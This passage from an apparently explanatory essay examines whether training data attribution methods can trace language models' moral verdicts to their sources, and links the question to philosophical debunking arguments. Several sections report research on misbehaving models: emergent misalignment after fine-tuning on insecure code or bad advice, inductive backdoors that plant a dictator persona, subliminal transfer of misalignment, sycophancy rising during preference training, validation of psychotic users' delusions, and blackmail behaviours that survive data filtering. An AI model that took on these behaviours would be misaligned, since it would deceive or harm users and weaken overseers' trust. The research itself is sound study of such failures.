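The design of the test may also partly explain this result. The query was the whole harmful reply. A training document that explains in numbered steps how to recycle paper could make that reply's words and layout more likely without making the model more willing to comply. A contrast between complying and refusing, like the difference of log probabilities in f, would remove some of this effect. The study shows that influence on a reply's text is a poor guide to what caused the behavior behind it, but it did not test how well a contrast would do.

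### Removing a pattern or a fact from the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues used contrasts and checked the sources more strictly. From a training corpus, they removed either every sentence with a certain grammatical pattern or every sentence they could find that supported a certain fact. They then trained one GPT-2-style model on the full corpus and another on what remained. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed sentences had presumably taught the full model those items. Finally, they ranked about 5 million sentences by influence on the full model and checked whether the removed sentences were at the top.

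They studied four patterns, including reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself") and quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars"). For a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the average percentages of the top ten sentences that contained the target pattern were:

| Pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
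| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | 100 |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | lower than K-FAC |
| Word order in questions | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | about the same as K-FAC |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | lower than K-FAC |

K-FAC is EK-FAC without the correction to the eigenvalues. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores sentences by the words they share with the query. It recovers reflexives perfectly because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, so contrasting them amounts to searching for that word.

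Increasing the training data from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens made little difference for three of the patterns. For reflexives, the scores were clearly better in the models trained on less text.

Facts were harder for these methods. For the model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, at most 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as a city and its country. For a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26 percent did. TrackStar did best, K-FAC came close, and gradient similarity was again the weakest. All of these results are far above chance, since only a tiny share of the 5 million sentences mention both parts. The contrastive BM25 search did worse because it could search only for the answer's name.

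Of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for the Wikipedia model, about 66 percent mentioned only one part of the fact, and 22 percent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to the step that scales every gradient to length 1, which gives a single name in a short text a lot of weight.

Their overall verdict is more favorable than these numbers suggest. In most cases, the removed sentences had higher scores on average than the rest of the corpus. They also argue that many apparent misses are relevant, since a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Their argument is supported by the fact that removing the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The model must have learned most of what it knew from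 the remaining text, or at least enough to guess the answers.

A weakness of the design is that the full and filtered models saw their data in different orders, so some of the 261 Wikipedia facts that only the full model knew may reflect chance rather than the missing sentences. Influence scores could hardly recover a source for those facts.

### How far the methods agree

Methods that estimate the same thing should produce similar rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, or shared words. Each method scored 1,000 training documents per model.

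Methods of different kinds rarely agreed. Rank correlations between gradient methods and embedding methods were negligible. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65 percent only when one method measured shared words and the other used embeddings. These patterns changed little from model to model.

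Even gradient similarity and influence functions had almost no rank correlation, although each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the methods can agree on pairs of documents while disagreeing about the whole ranking. However, their test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a completely reversed ranking also counts as predictable. Two methods could rank the documents similarly for some queries and in nearly opposite orders for others. For a moral verdict, opposite orders would mean that the methods disagree about whether a document supports or opposes it.

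Different ways of computing the same influence method can also produce different scores. Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC scores computed from compressed gradients with scores computed using the query batching of Grosse and colleagues. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.75, depending on the grammatical pattern. The share of correct sentences in the top ten varied much less, staying within 6 percentage points of the best version.

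Low agreement between rankings means that a document's place in one ranking is weak evidence until somebody tests how the document affected the model. It doesn't show which method is wrong, and keyword search was not designed to measure causes.

### Retraining without the highest-ranked sentences

The best reply to the sceptics comes from such a test. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five language models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by their influence on the models' preference for correct sentences over incorrect ones. They excluded every sentence that their filters identified as containing the pattern and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus.

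Then they retrained each model from scratch without those 60,000 influential sentences, keeping the same starting parameters and data order. As a control, they retrained each model without 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy on new test sentences more than removing the random ones, for all 15 patterns and all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

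Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary can't account for the result. Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3 points, so the method had found sentences that mattered for a particular pattern rather than sentences useful for language in general.

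These results answer part of the theoretical objection. Dai and colleagues accept that their scores approximate the PBRF and don't directly predict the effects of retraining, but the scores picked out data that made a large difference when the models were trained from scratch. The results also suggest that the precision figures from Sindlinger and colleagues are too pessimistic. For 14 of the 15 patterns, fewer than 19 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the pattern, so a top-ranked sentence without it may well be a real source.

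The test supports only the ranking of a large group. It doesn't show that the first-ranked sentence mattered more than the thousandth, or that any single sentence had a noticeable effect. The combined effect of many examples also may not equal the sum of their separate effects. The models were small and went through the corpus 40 times, far more often than a large language model sees most of its pretraining text. The largest losses were generally on patterns that the models had barely learned in the first place.

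### Why moral verdicts are harder

Some of these problems, such as early stopping and a rough estimate of the inverse Hessian, affect all queries equally. Others should be worse for moral verdicts.

The Bregman term in the PBRF penalizes changes that would alter the model's predictions on many other texts. Few predictions depend on the capital of Poland, so a document about Warsaw can have a large influence on the model's answer to a question about it. A general idea of cruelty affects predictions in millions of stories, reviews and court reports. Documents that taught the model this idea should therefore receive low scores, while texts about the particular gas in question receive high ones. *Steering by Influence* presents this tendency as an advantage, since the curvature correction favors influence on a specific concept over changes that affect the model broadly. But it could hide the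 main sources of a verdict that rests on a broad moral concept.

Shared vocabulary is also a bigger problem for moral judgments than for facts, because a ranking full of documents that merely mention pigs would look convincing. With facts, a reader can see that a sentence about Buenos Aires doesn't say which country the city is in. A contrast between answers helps, but "wrong" and "not wrong" differ only in the word "not". The contrast could therefore favor sentences that show how people use negation, just as the keyword contrast for reflexives became a search for one pronoun. Researchers could reduce this risk by also using pairs such as "cruel" and "humane".

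Results for moral verdicts are also harder to check. Sindlinger and colleagues could find the relevant sentences with a grammatical parser or a list of names, but no filter can find every text that might teach a model that causing pain is wrong, so nobody can calculate what share of those texts a method recovers. The test that Dai and colleagues used would still work for moral verdicts, because it needs a filter only to exclude the obvious sources.

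Schoenegger and Roth found that, in post-training data, examples of an assistant refusing an unsafe request were often close to examples of one stating its knowledge cutoff date, even though the topics were unrelated. This happened with gradients, internal states and embeddings. A search for the source of a moral refusal could therefore return examples that taught the model how an assistant talks about its own limits.

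Finally, the random seed matters more when a verdict is close. A model that has learned the capital of Poland will prefer "Warsaw" by a wide margin whatever its seed. On a contested moral question, f might be 0.2 with one seed and −0.2 with another, even though both models trained on the same documents. No document could then explain why one model condemns the act and the other permits it. Attribution could at most explain the average of f over many seeds, and each additional seed requires another training run.

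## The case that moral judgments come from whole datasets, not single examples

A method that correctly ranked every training example by influence might still not show where a moral judgment came from. On one view, a model's values reflect the net effect of the whole dataset, so even the highest-ranked document or label cannot explain them on its own.

### Every behavior has a top-ranked example

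Any set of scores has a highest one, so an attribution method always returns a top example. The preference data for Olmo 3 contain about 260,000 pairs, according to Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging*. If their influence scores were purely random noise that followed a bell curve, the highest would still typically be about 4.5 standard deviations above the average, which would look impressive.

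*Where do LLM values come from* reports that, after preference training, Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter assistant had learned to validate the delusions of users in a psychotic state. The researchers scored every preference pair for its influence on this behavior. The highest-scoring pair favored compliance over refusal, and the lowest-scoring pair favored refusal. The model had trained on both, so the ranking doesn't explain why the model learned to comply rather than refuse. The test prompt may have resembled the highest-scoring pair more closely, or the model may have learned a general habit of helping rather than refusing.

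Influences for and against a verdict also cancel at the minimum of the training loss, as they did for the five ratings. A model that condemns gassing pigs and one that permits it would both have balanced influences, so the balance can't explain why their verdicts differ.

The top-ranked examples may still have an effect, but finding them is a weak test of whether anyone understands the behavior. The researchers propose a harder test, predicting from a dataset alone how training on it will change a model's values.

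### How Olmo 3's values changed

To know what there was to predict, they first measured the values of Olmo 3 at each stage of training. They used 43,960 queries, each of which involves an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "trauma responsiveness" and "luxury". Every query comes with 14 sample answers by Claude 4 Opus, which range from strongly opposing to strongly favoring each of the two values. A judge model compared Olmo's answer with these samples and decided how far it favored each value. The researchers then treated each query as a match between the two values and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every value a score s such that

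P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + e^(s_b − s_a))

A value that leads another by one point should therefore win about 73 percent of their matches.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO changed the ranking most. Supervised fine-tuning, which included explicit safety data, raised safety-related values, and DPO lowered them again. The final reinforcement learning changed the ranking least. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models trained on the same preference data became easier to trick into answering harmful requests, although the developers had carefully curated it.

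The queries measure which considerations an answer favors rather than whether the model classifies an act as wrong, so the results are only indirect evidence about its moral verdicts.

### Predicting the change from the data

The researchers represented each training example i as a vector dᵢ, which they computed in three ways. The first used gradients, which give the direction in which the example would push the model's activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next). The second used differences between activations. For fine-tuning, they subtracted the activations on the model's own answer from those on the training answer, and for DPO, they subtracted the activations on the rejected reply from those on the chosen one. The third compared the texts using a separate embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning.

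They also built a vector u_v for each value v from the sample answers. The predicted change in the value is then

(1/n) Σ dᵢ · u_v

the average alignment between the n training examples and the value. The researchers ranked the values by this number and compared the result with the actual changes after training.

The correlations were generally positive. Activation differences worked best for DPO, and text embeddings worked best for supervised fine-tuning. Sun, Conmy and Engels report a rank correlation of 0.741 from activation differences for Olmo's DPO stage in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short version of the study. When the researchers trained Olmo on faulty code, some safety-related values fell. Text embeddings failed in this case because they represented the data only as ordinary programming requests, while activation differences still gave a moderate correlation. What a model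 learns from a dataset seems to depend partly on how that particular model represents the data.

Predictions from only 1 percent of a dataset were similar to those from the full dataset. This is evidence against a source in a handful of examples, but it doesn't show that the values are spread widely, because a few thousand examples could still be responsible. The prediction depends only on an average, which a small random sample is enough to estimate. Suppose 5 percent of the 260,000 preference pairs contained the whole signal. A random sample of 2,600 pairs would include about 130 of them, give or take 11, and would predict nearly the same change.

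A bigger problem is that many of the values may not be separate. For some of them, such as "intellectual property rights", the sample answers that favor the value most are consistently refusals. When the researchers compared 12 leading models, many models' value rankings correlated strongly with how often each value's top sample answers were refusals. The correlation was positive for Claude models and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. So a ranking of 265 values may mostly reflect how readily a model refuses. Sun and colleagues conclude that most of Olmo's change during DPO came from refusing less, and that their method was probably detecting this simpler tendency. When they wrote a new set of queries and sample answers without refusals, changes in the values still correlated with refusal, though less strongly.

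Two further experiments help explain what happens to opposing examples. Fine-tuning Olmo on only the safer half of a set of real chatbot conversations made it safer than fine-tuning on the whole set, so the other half had been limiting the improvement. Training Olmo on the harmlessness part of the HH dataset made it less safe, although the chosen replies there are safer than the rejected ones. Even the chosen replies were less safe than what Olmo would have written itself, so the labels alone would have been a misleading guide to the data's effect on this model.

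The researchers call their prediction results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations are too simple. Their evidence that values shift together is stronger than their evidence that anyone can predict the shift from the data.

### Attributing a direction instead of an answer

Part of the trouble with single examples may come from using a single answer as the query. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a direction v in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". If a(x) stands for the activations at one layer when the model reads a text x, the trait's strength is

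c(x) = v · a(x)

and c takes the place of f in the influence formula, which becomes −∇cᵀH⁻¹∇L. The score estimates how much a training example strengthens the trait on that text, whatever words the model uses to express it.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that each mixed ordinary answers with an equal number of bad ones. The bad answers were extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to math problems. They then removed the examples that an attribution method scored highest or lowest, retrained the model and had a judge model rate how evil its answers were. On all four datasets, removing examples chosen by Concept Influence changed the ratings more reliably than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training on a small selection could also have a larger effect than training on everything. In a summary of the work,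 Kowal and colleagues report that the evil score for insecure code was about 1 percent after training on the full dataset and about 10 percent after training on only its most influential part.

For one test answer, about violent revenge, the researchers also grouped the training examples by topic. Ordinary influence functions favored groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence favored groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

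Concept Influence is no faster than the ordinary method. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161, and neither figure includes computing the inverse Hessian. The speed-ups in the paper come from two approximations that use no gradients:

| Method | What it computes for a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | Full influence on the trait | 1,170 s |
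| Projection Difference | v · (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer) | 142 s |
| Vector Filter | v · (activations on the training answer) | 57 s |

The Olmo researchers predicted the effects of fine-tuning by averaging what is essentially Projection Difference. Both approximations did well when the training data resembled the test questions. On the wrong math solutions, which have little in common with questions about revenge, Vector Filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

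For the question about gassing pigs, v might be a direction for cruelty. The attribution would then depend on whether that direction represents cruelty or something broader. Like the components that Liga's team studied, a direction that looks moral could instead represent general disapproval. Concept Influence also scores examples one at a time, so it improves the query but doesn't explain why the opposing examples were outweighed.

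### Moral change from data about other things

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad answers to a narrow task begins to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang's team at OpenAI got the same effect by training on wrong advice in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and math. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o's suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect.

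To find out what had changed, the researchers split the model's activations into 2.1 million features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to find patterns that are each active only occasionally. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", had the strongest control over the behavior. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the change in the model trained on insecure code.

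These results suggest that the fine-tuning data strengthened a character the model could already play. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) also reports that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If the bad car advice caused a model to recommend robbing a bank, it would be correct to attribute the recommendation to that advice. But the moral outlook behind the recommendation isn't in the car advice, and presumably comes from pretraining text about criminals and villains.

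Political views can shift in the same way. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions with left- or right-leaning answers and found that its answers also leaned the same way on subjects far from economics.

Such data do have some moral content. Giving someone insecure code without a warning is itself wrong, and the model seems to respond to that. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that the broad misbehavior did not appear when the training data presented the insecure code as teaching material. A careful reader could therefore find something morally relevant in the examples, though probably not by searching for moral vocabulary.

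Such a reader would find nothing in the data used for subliminal learning. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), repeated in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything other than numbers. A student model trained on the lists becomes more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal. Magistrali's team applied this idea to comparisons between lists in the preference-label experiments described earlier.

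The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues raised the share of answers that named wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 percent with LoRA adapters of rank 32 (the rank sets how many independent changes an adapter can make to a layer). The share was only 1.0 percent with rank 2 and 10.3 percent with rank 512. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, did not produce the effect. Even at rank 32, the share was only 12.9 percent when the researchers tested the student without the standard opening instruction used in training. Subliminal learning may therefore explain little about models that companies train in full, and a preference for wolves isn't a moral view. But according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students can also inherit misalignment this way. The subjects on which the misalignment is strongest depend on the teacher, and the amount the student inherits depends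 on the data.

In these experiments, finding the training data that gave a model a value would not show what the value is, as it usually would. An attribution method could identify the right lists of numbers, and retraining could confirm that they caused the change, but someone reading the lists would learn nothing about the value. That information would be in the instruction to the teacher, which isn't part of the student's training data.

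### How two examples can matter together

So far each example has had an effect of its own, however small. Examples can also matter only in combination. Suppose a model condemns the gassing of pigs only if it has learned two things, that the gas distresses them and that causing distress is wrong. Let u be 1 if it has learned the first and 0 otherwise, let w be the same for the second, and let the verdict be f = u · w. A veterinary report teaches the first and an ethics essay the second. Compare this with two identical leaflets, either of which is enough to teach the whole verdict:

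| Training data | Verdict with report and essay | Verdict with two leaflets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither text | 0 | 0 |
| First text only | 0 | 1 |
| Second text only | 0 | 1 |
| Both texts | 1 | 1 |

Adding the report and the essay moves the verdict from 0 to 1, but adding only one of them has no effect. The verdict stays at 1 if either leaflet is removed and falls to 0 only if both are. Removing both documents in either pair therefore changes the verdict by −1, but summing the leave-one-out effects gives a different total. The sum is −2 for the report and the essay, since removing either one lowers the verdict by 1, and 0 for the leaflets.

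Standard group attribution does add up the single scores, as Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. They propose an extra term,

½ δᵀ H_f δ

where δ is the estimated movement of the parameters when the group is removed and H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f. For the report and the essay, the true movement is −1 in both u and w, and the extra term is +1, which corrects the sum from −2 to −1. It can't correct the sum for the leaflets. Each leaflet's own removal leaves the parameters where they are, so the estimated movement for the pair is zero as well. In tests on six combinations of dataset and model, none of them a language model, the new estimate tracked the results of retraining much better than the plain sum.

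In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that the plain sum still correlated well with the real effects of removing groups of examples from a range of real datasets, even where its errors were large. They also showed theoretically that this correlation need not hold in general.

Joint effects also occur in language models. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird, all from a user called Michael and all answered with a name that has been out of use since the 19th century. When Michael then asked general questions, 8.1 percent of the answers sounded as if they came from that century. Adding 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised the figure to 71.9 percent. Training on current names alone had almost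 no effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the added examples provide a contrast, since the original 600 don't establish whether the old-fashioned style goes with Michael or with questions about birds.

Someone who tested the two sets separately would have found no problem with either. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes another experiment, in which a model was trained on 90 harmless biographical details that together matched a notorious dictator, though no single detail identified him. The model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. A moral outlook could likewise depend on a combination of texts, and scoring each text separately would not show which combination mattered.

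### Finding the source in a group

Defenders of attribution can accept much of this and look for groups of examples instead. The best evidence for them comes from emergent misalignment itself. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They ranked the examples by influence, removed a fifth of them and retrained the model 12 times for each condition:

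| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |

The scores therefore identified groups of data that affected the rate, and they were informative across the whole ranking. When the researchers trained separate models on successive tenths of the ranked data, the model trained on the most influential tenth had a rate about 20 percentage points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points lower.

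But the same experiments also support the view that the whole dataset is the source. Training on a random 5 percent of the examples, about 295 of them, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. Training only on examples with little influence also made the model misaligned. Much of the effect seems to come from something that nearly all the examples share. Paulo and colleagues could not determine why some examples were more influential than others. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher for influence, but selecting examples by these qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence.

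The ranking also depended on the model, so a group that is an important source for one model can be a minor one for another. Scores from different training runs of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and were sometimes negative for the other two datasets.

Retraining can also identify sources in real preference data. In the Goodfire study mentioned in the first section, an earlier Olmo model complied with dangerous requests that came with harmless formatting instructions. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced this behavior to preference pairs. They reduced it by 63 percent by removing the top-ranked pairs, and by 78 percent by swapping the chosen and rejected replies in those pairs. The larger effect of swapping is further evidence that the labels mattered, not just the subjects of the replies.

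A group can also be a whole component of the dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's rate of agreeing with users to please them more than doubled during DPO. The preference data include 125,000 pairs built with a simple heuristic and another 125,000 in which a GPT model judged the replies. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less of this agreement than training on the heuristic pairs, so how the pairs were built made a difference.

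Even a hidden trait may be detectable in a dataset as a whole. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers selected 25,000 of 740,000 ordinary preference pairs so that training on them would make a model more sycophantic or misaligned. They chose pairs by how much an instruction to show the trait changed a teacher model's preference between the two replies. An algorithm that searches for a text with the same effect as the data then recovered instructions that reflected the trait. This comes close to identifying a value from its source, but the source is the full set of 25,000 pairs, none of which expresses the value on its own.

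Removing a group of training examples can leave a behavior in place even when rewriting their answers eliminates it. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes small sets of prompts where having a different teacher model write the answers eliminated unwanted behaviors, including blackmail, but dropping the prompts did not. The researchers don't know which remaining examples, or which features of them, preserved the behavior. If a moral judgment spread through a dataset in this way, it could survive filtering out the highest-scoring group even if that group had contributed to it.

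## The case that a known source can discredit or support a moral judgment

Suppose an attribution method links a chatbot's condemnation of gassing pigs to a particular set of texts, and retraining without those texts reverses the verdict. It isn't obvious that the person who asked the question should care, because the source of the chatbot's answer doesn't change whether using the gas is wrong. Philosophers call rejecting a claim merely because of its origin the genetic fallacy. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, Marx's critics would still have to find flaws in the reasons he gave.

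Some origins do matter, though. People who learn that they formed a belief by flipping a coin should give it up unless they have other grounds for it, because the coin has no connection with the truth. Defenders of debunking arguments think many moral beliefs similarly come from sources unconnected with the truth. If the same reasoning applies to a model's verdicts, users could use a trace to judge how far to trust them.

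### The structure of a debunking argument

Kahane gives all debunking arguments the same form:

1. **Causal premise.** Some process X explains why a person believes that p.
2. **Epistemic premise.** X is off track, meaning that it does not track the truth.
3. **Conclusion.** The person's belief that p is unjustified.

The philosopher Richard Joyce uses a thought experiment about a pill to show how learning the source of a belief can discredit it. In the version that Dale and Saad (2024) give in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The discovery takes away your grounds for the belief, so you should stop relying on it, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. One species of baobab does grow wild in Australia. Philosophers call a discovery that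 undermines the support for a belief in this way an undercutting defeater.

A debunking argument therefore can't establish the opposite view. If the chatbot condemned the gas only because of a slogan, that is no evidence that the gas is acceptable. The people who think it acceptable may have got their view from an equally bad source.

The argument doesn't depend on whether a language model has beliefs, because the belief in question can be the user's. If a user comes to think an act is wrong because of a chatbot's verdict, the user is treating that verdict as evidence, and facts about where it came from can undercut it.

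### What the premises must establish

The best-known debunking arguments in ethics concern evolution. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Creatures that treated a threat to their survival as a reason to approach it would have left few descendants, while those that cared for their young and returned favors would have left more. Many widely shared judgments fit this pattern, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help others that have groomed them or shared food with them.

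Street directs this argument at realists, who hold that some truths about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Realists can say that natural selection has no relation to these truths, but then most of our value judgments are probably wrong. Or they can say that selection favored ancestors who grasped these truths, which Street rejects as bad science. She concludes that realism is mistaken and that truths about value depend on our attitudes.

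Kahane argues that the causal premise must show that an off-track process explains a belief so fully that it leaves no room for processes that do track the truth. Finding an off-track influence isn't enough, since every belief has some. If Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but that doesn't count against his belief. The off-track process must also explain why the person still holds the belief, because people sometimes acquire a belief for a bad reason and later find good ones. Kahane finds Street's premise ambiguous here. If evolution explains only some of our values, or explains some more than others, we should lose confidence in them in proportion instead of giving them all up.

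This standard is demanding for training data too. Examples that taught the model to answer in one word might have a large influence on f, the log-odds of "wrong" over "not wrong", but nobody would reject the verdict because of them. Even a morally relevant source may explain only part of a behavior. When Paulo's team removed the most influential fifth of their examples of bad career advice, most of the misalignment remained, so much of it could have had other causes.

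The epistemic premise requires a claim about how the process relates to moral truth, and Kahane points out that this claim usually presupposes realism. If moral truths depend on our deepest attitudes, there is no independent truth for those attitudes to track. The same trace can therefore have opposite implications. Suppose the verdict on the gas comes from thousands of texts in which people express their views after careful reflection. This is an excellent source for someone who believes that such reflection determines what is right. A realist would still ask whether the reflection led to the truth. But Dale and Saad explain that the first view doesn't protect every verdict. If moral truth is what people would accept with full information, evidence that they would abandon a belief after learning its origin counts against it.

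### Why attribution supplies only the causal premise

An attribution score relates training examples to a model's output. It contains no information about how either relates to moral truth, so it can support the causal premise but not the epistemic one.

Suppose attribution traces a model's judgment that slaughtering pigs with gas is wrong to leaflets from an animal-welfare group. One reader thinks the group condemns every slaughter method to raise money, and another thinks its staff watched the pigs and honestly reported what they saw. Both can accept the influence scores and the retraining results. They disagree about whether the group would have condemned the gas if the pigs had shown no distress, and they would have to investigate the group to settle that. To decide whether the leaflets support the judgment, they would also need the moral premise that an animal's distress counts against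 a practice. Someone who denies this premise could accept that the leaflets are accurate and still regard them as a bad source for the judgment.

A critic who calls a source off track must also check that the charge doesn't apply to their own view. Kahane makes this point against utilitarians such as Peter Singer, who use evolutionary explanations to debunk other people's moral intuitions. Evolution may explain why we care less about distant strangers than about people nearby, but it also explains why we care about anyone. An egoist could use the second explanation to debunk all altruism. Likewise, the objection that "the model only learned this from people on the internet" applies to the verdict that the gas is wrong, to the verdict that it is fine, and to most of the model's accurate statements about chemistry. A debunker who wants to discredit only one verdict has to show that its sources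 are worse than those of its rivals.

### How much confidence a trace should remove

Yeo, in *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* (2022), asks how confident someone should be in a belief rather than whether the belief is justified. Yeo treats a moral intuition like the result of a medical test, with a rate of true positives and a rate of false positives. The same analysis can apply to a chatbot's verdict.

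Suppose a user has no opinion about the gas and gives a credence of 0.5 to the claim that using it is wrong. The user thinks the chatbot would produce this verdict 90 percent of the time if it were correct and 30 percent of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' theorem, the user's credence after reading the verdict should be

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

The user then learns that the verdict came from a slogan copied across thousands of pages. The slogan would have been there whatever the gas did to the pigs, so the chatbot would have condemned the gas equally often either way. If both rates are 90 percent, the formula gives 0.45/0.90, or 0.5, and any other pair of equal rates gives the same result. The verdict no longer counts as evidence, and the user's credence returns to 0.5.

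Other findings would have other effects:

| What the trace suggests | Rate if the gas is wrong | Rate if it isn't | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 30% | 0.75 |
| The model could easily have missed that the gas is wrong | 60% | 30% | 0.67 |
| The model would often condemn a harmless gas | 90% | 60% | 0.60 |
| The verdict would appear equally often either way | 90% | 90% | 0.50 |
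| The model would rarely condemn a harmless gas | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |

Yeo proves that if the verdict is at least some evidence for the claim, raising the rate of false positives by 30 points weakens that evidence more than lowering the rate of true positives by the same amount. Learning that the chatbot would have condemned the gas anyway therefore weakens the evidence more than learning that it might easily have failed to condemn it.

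The effect of a trace also depends on what the user thought before. A user who already had a credence of 0.8, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, goes back to 0.8. A user who never gave weight to a chatbot's moral opinions has no change to undo, and might become more confident if the sources are better than expected.

The calculation assumes that the source of the verdict has no bearing on the moral question. Critics of evolutionary debunking reject the corresponding assumption about evolution. For example, if wellbeing is good, and whatever helps creatures survive also tends to promote their wellbeing, evolution may have pushed us towards some true moral beliefs. The slogan could have a similar defense. If it spread because people who had seen the gas in use were horrified, its popularity is some evidence that the gas is cruel.

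The two rates are hard to estimate. A doctor can try a test on patients whose diagnosis is certain, but contested moral questions have no certain answers. The 90 and 30 percent would have to come from easier questions that almost everyone agrees on, and a model that does well on those may do worse on the question about the gas.

### Evolution, experiments and retraining

The causal premise is a weak point of evolutionary debunking. Street admits that her claims about evolution are speculative and makes her argument conditional on them. Kahane says the evolutionary explanations in recent ethics are far from filling in the necessary details, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about Street's and Joyce's hypotheses. A causal premise is easier to support when researchers can observe the cause, change it and predict what will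 follow. Researchers can't subject early humans to different selection pressures and compare their morals, but they can change the wording of a moral dilemma and see whether people's judgments change.

A model that researchers can retrain seems to meet this standard better than humans do. With an open model such as Olmo 3, they can read the training data, remove or rewrite part of it, and use influence scores to predict the result before they retrain. MAGIC's scores correctly ranked the effects of leaving out Wikipedia edits in all ten runs that Brazilek's team tested. No evolutionary hypothesis about morality has passed a comparable test.

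Researchers have met this standard only for small models, for fine-tuning and for groups of examples, and most companies don't publish their training data.

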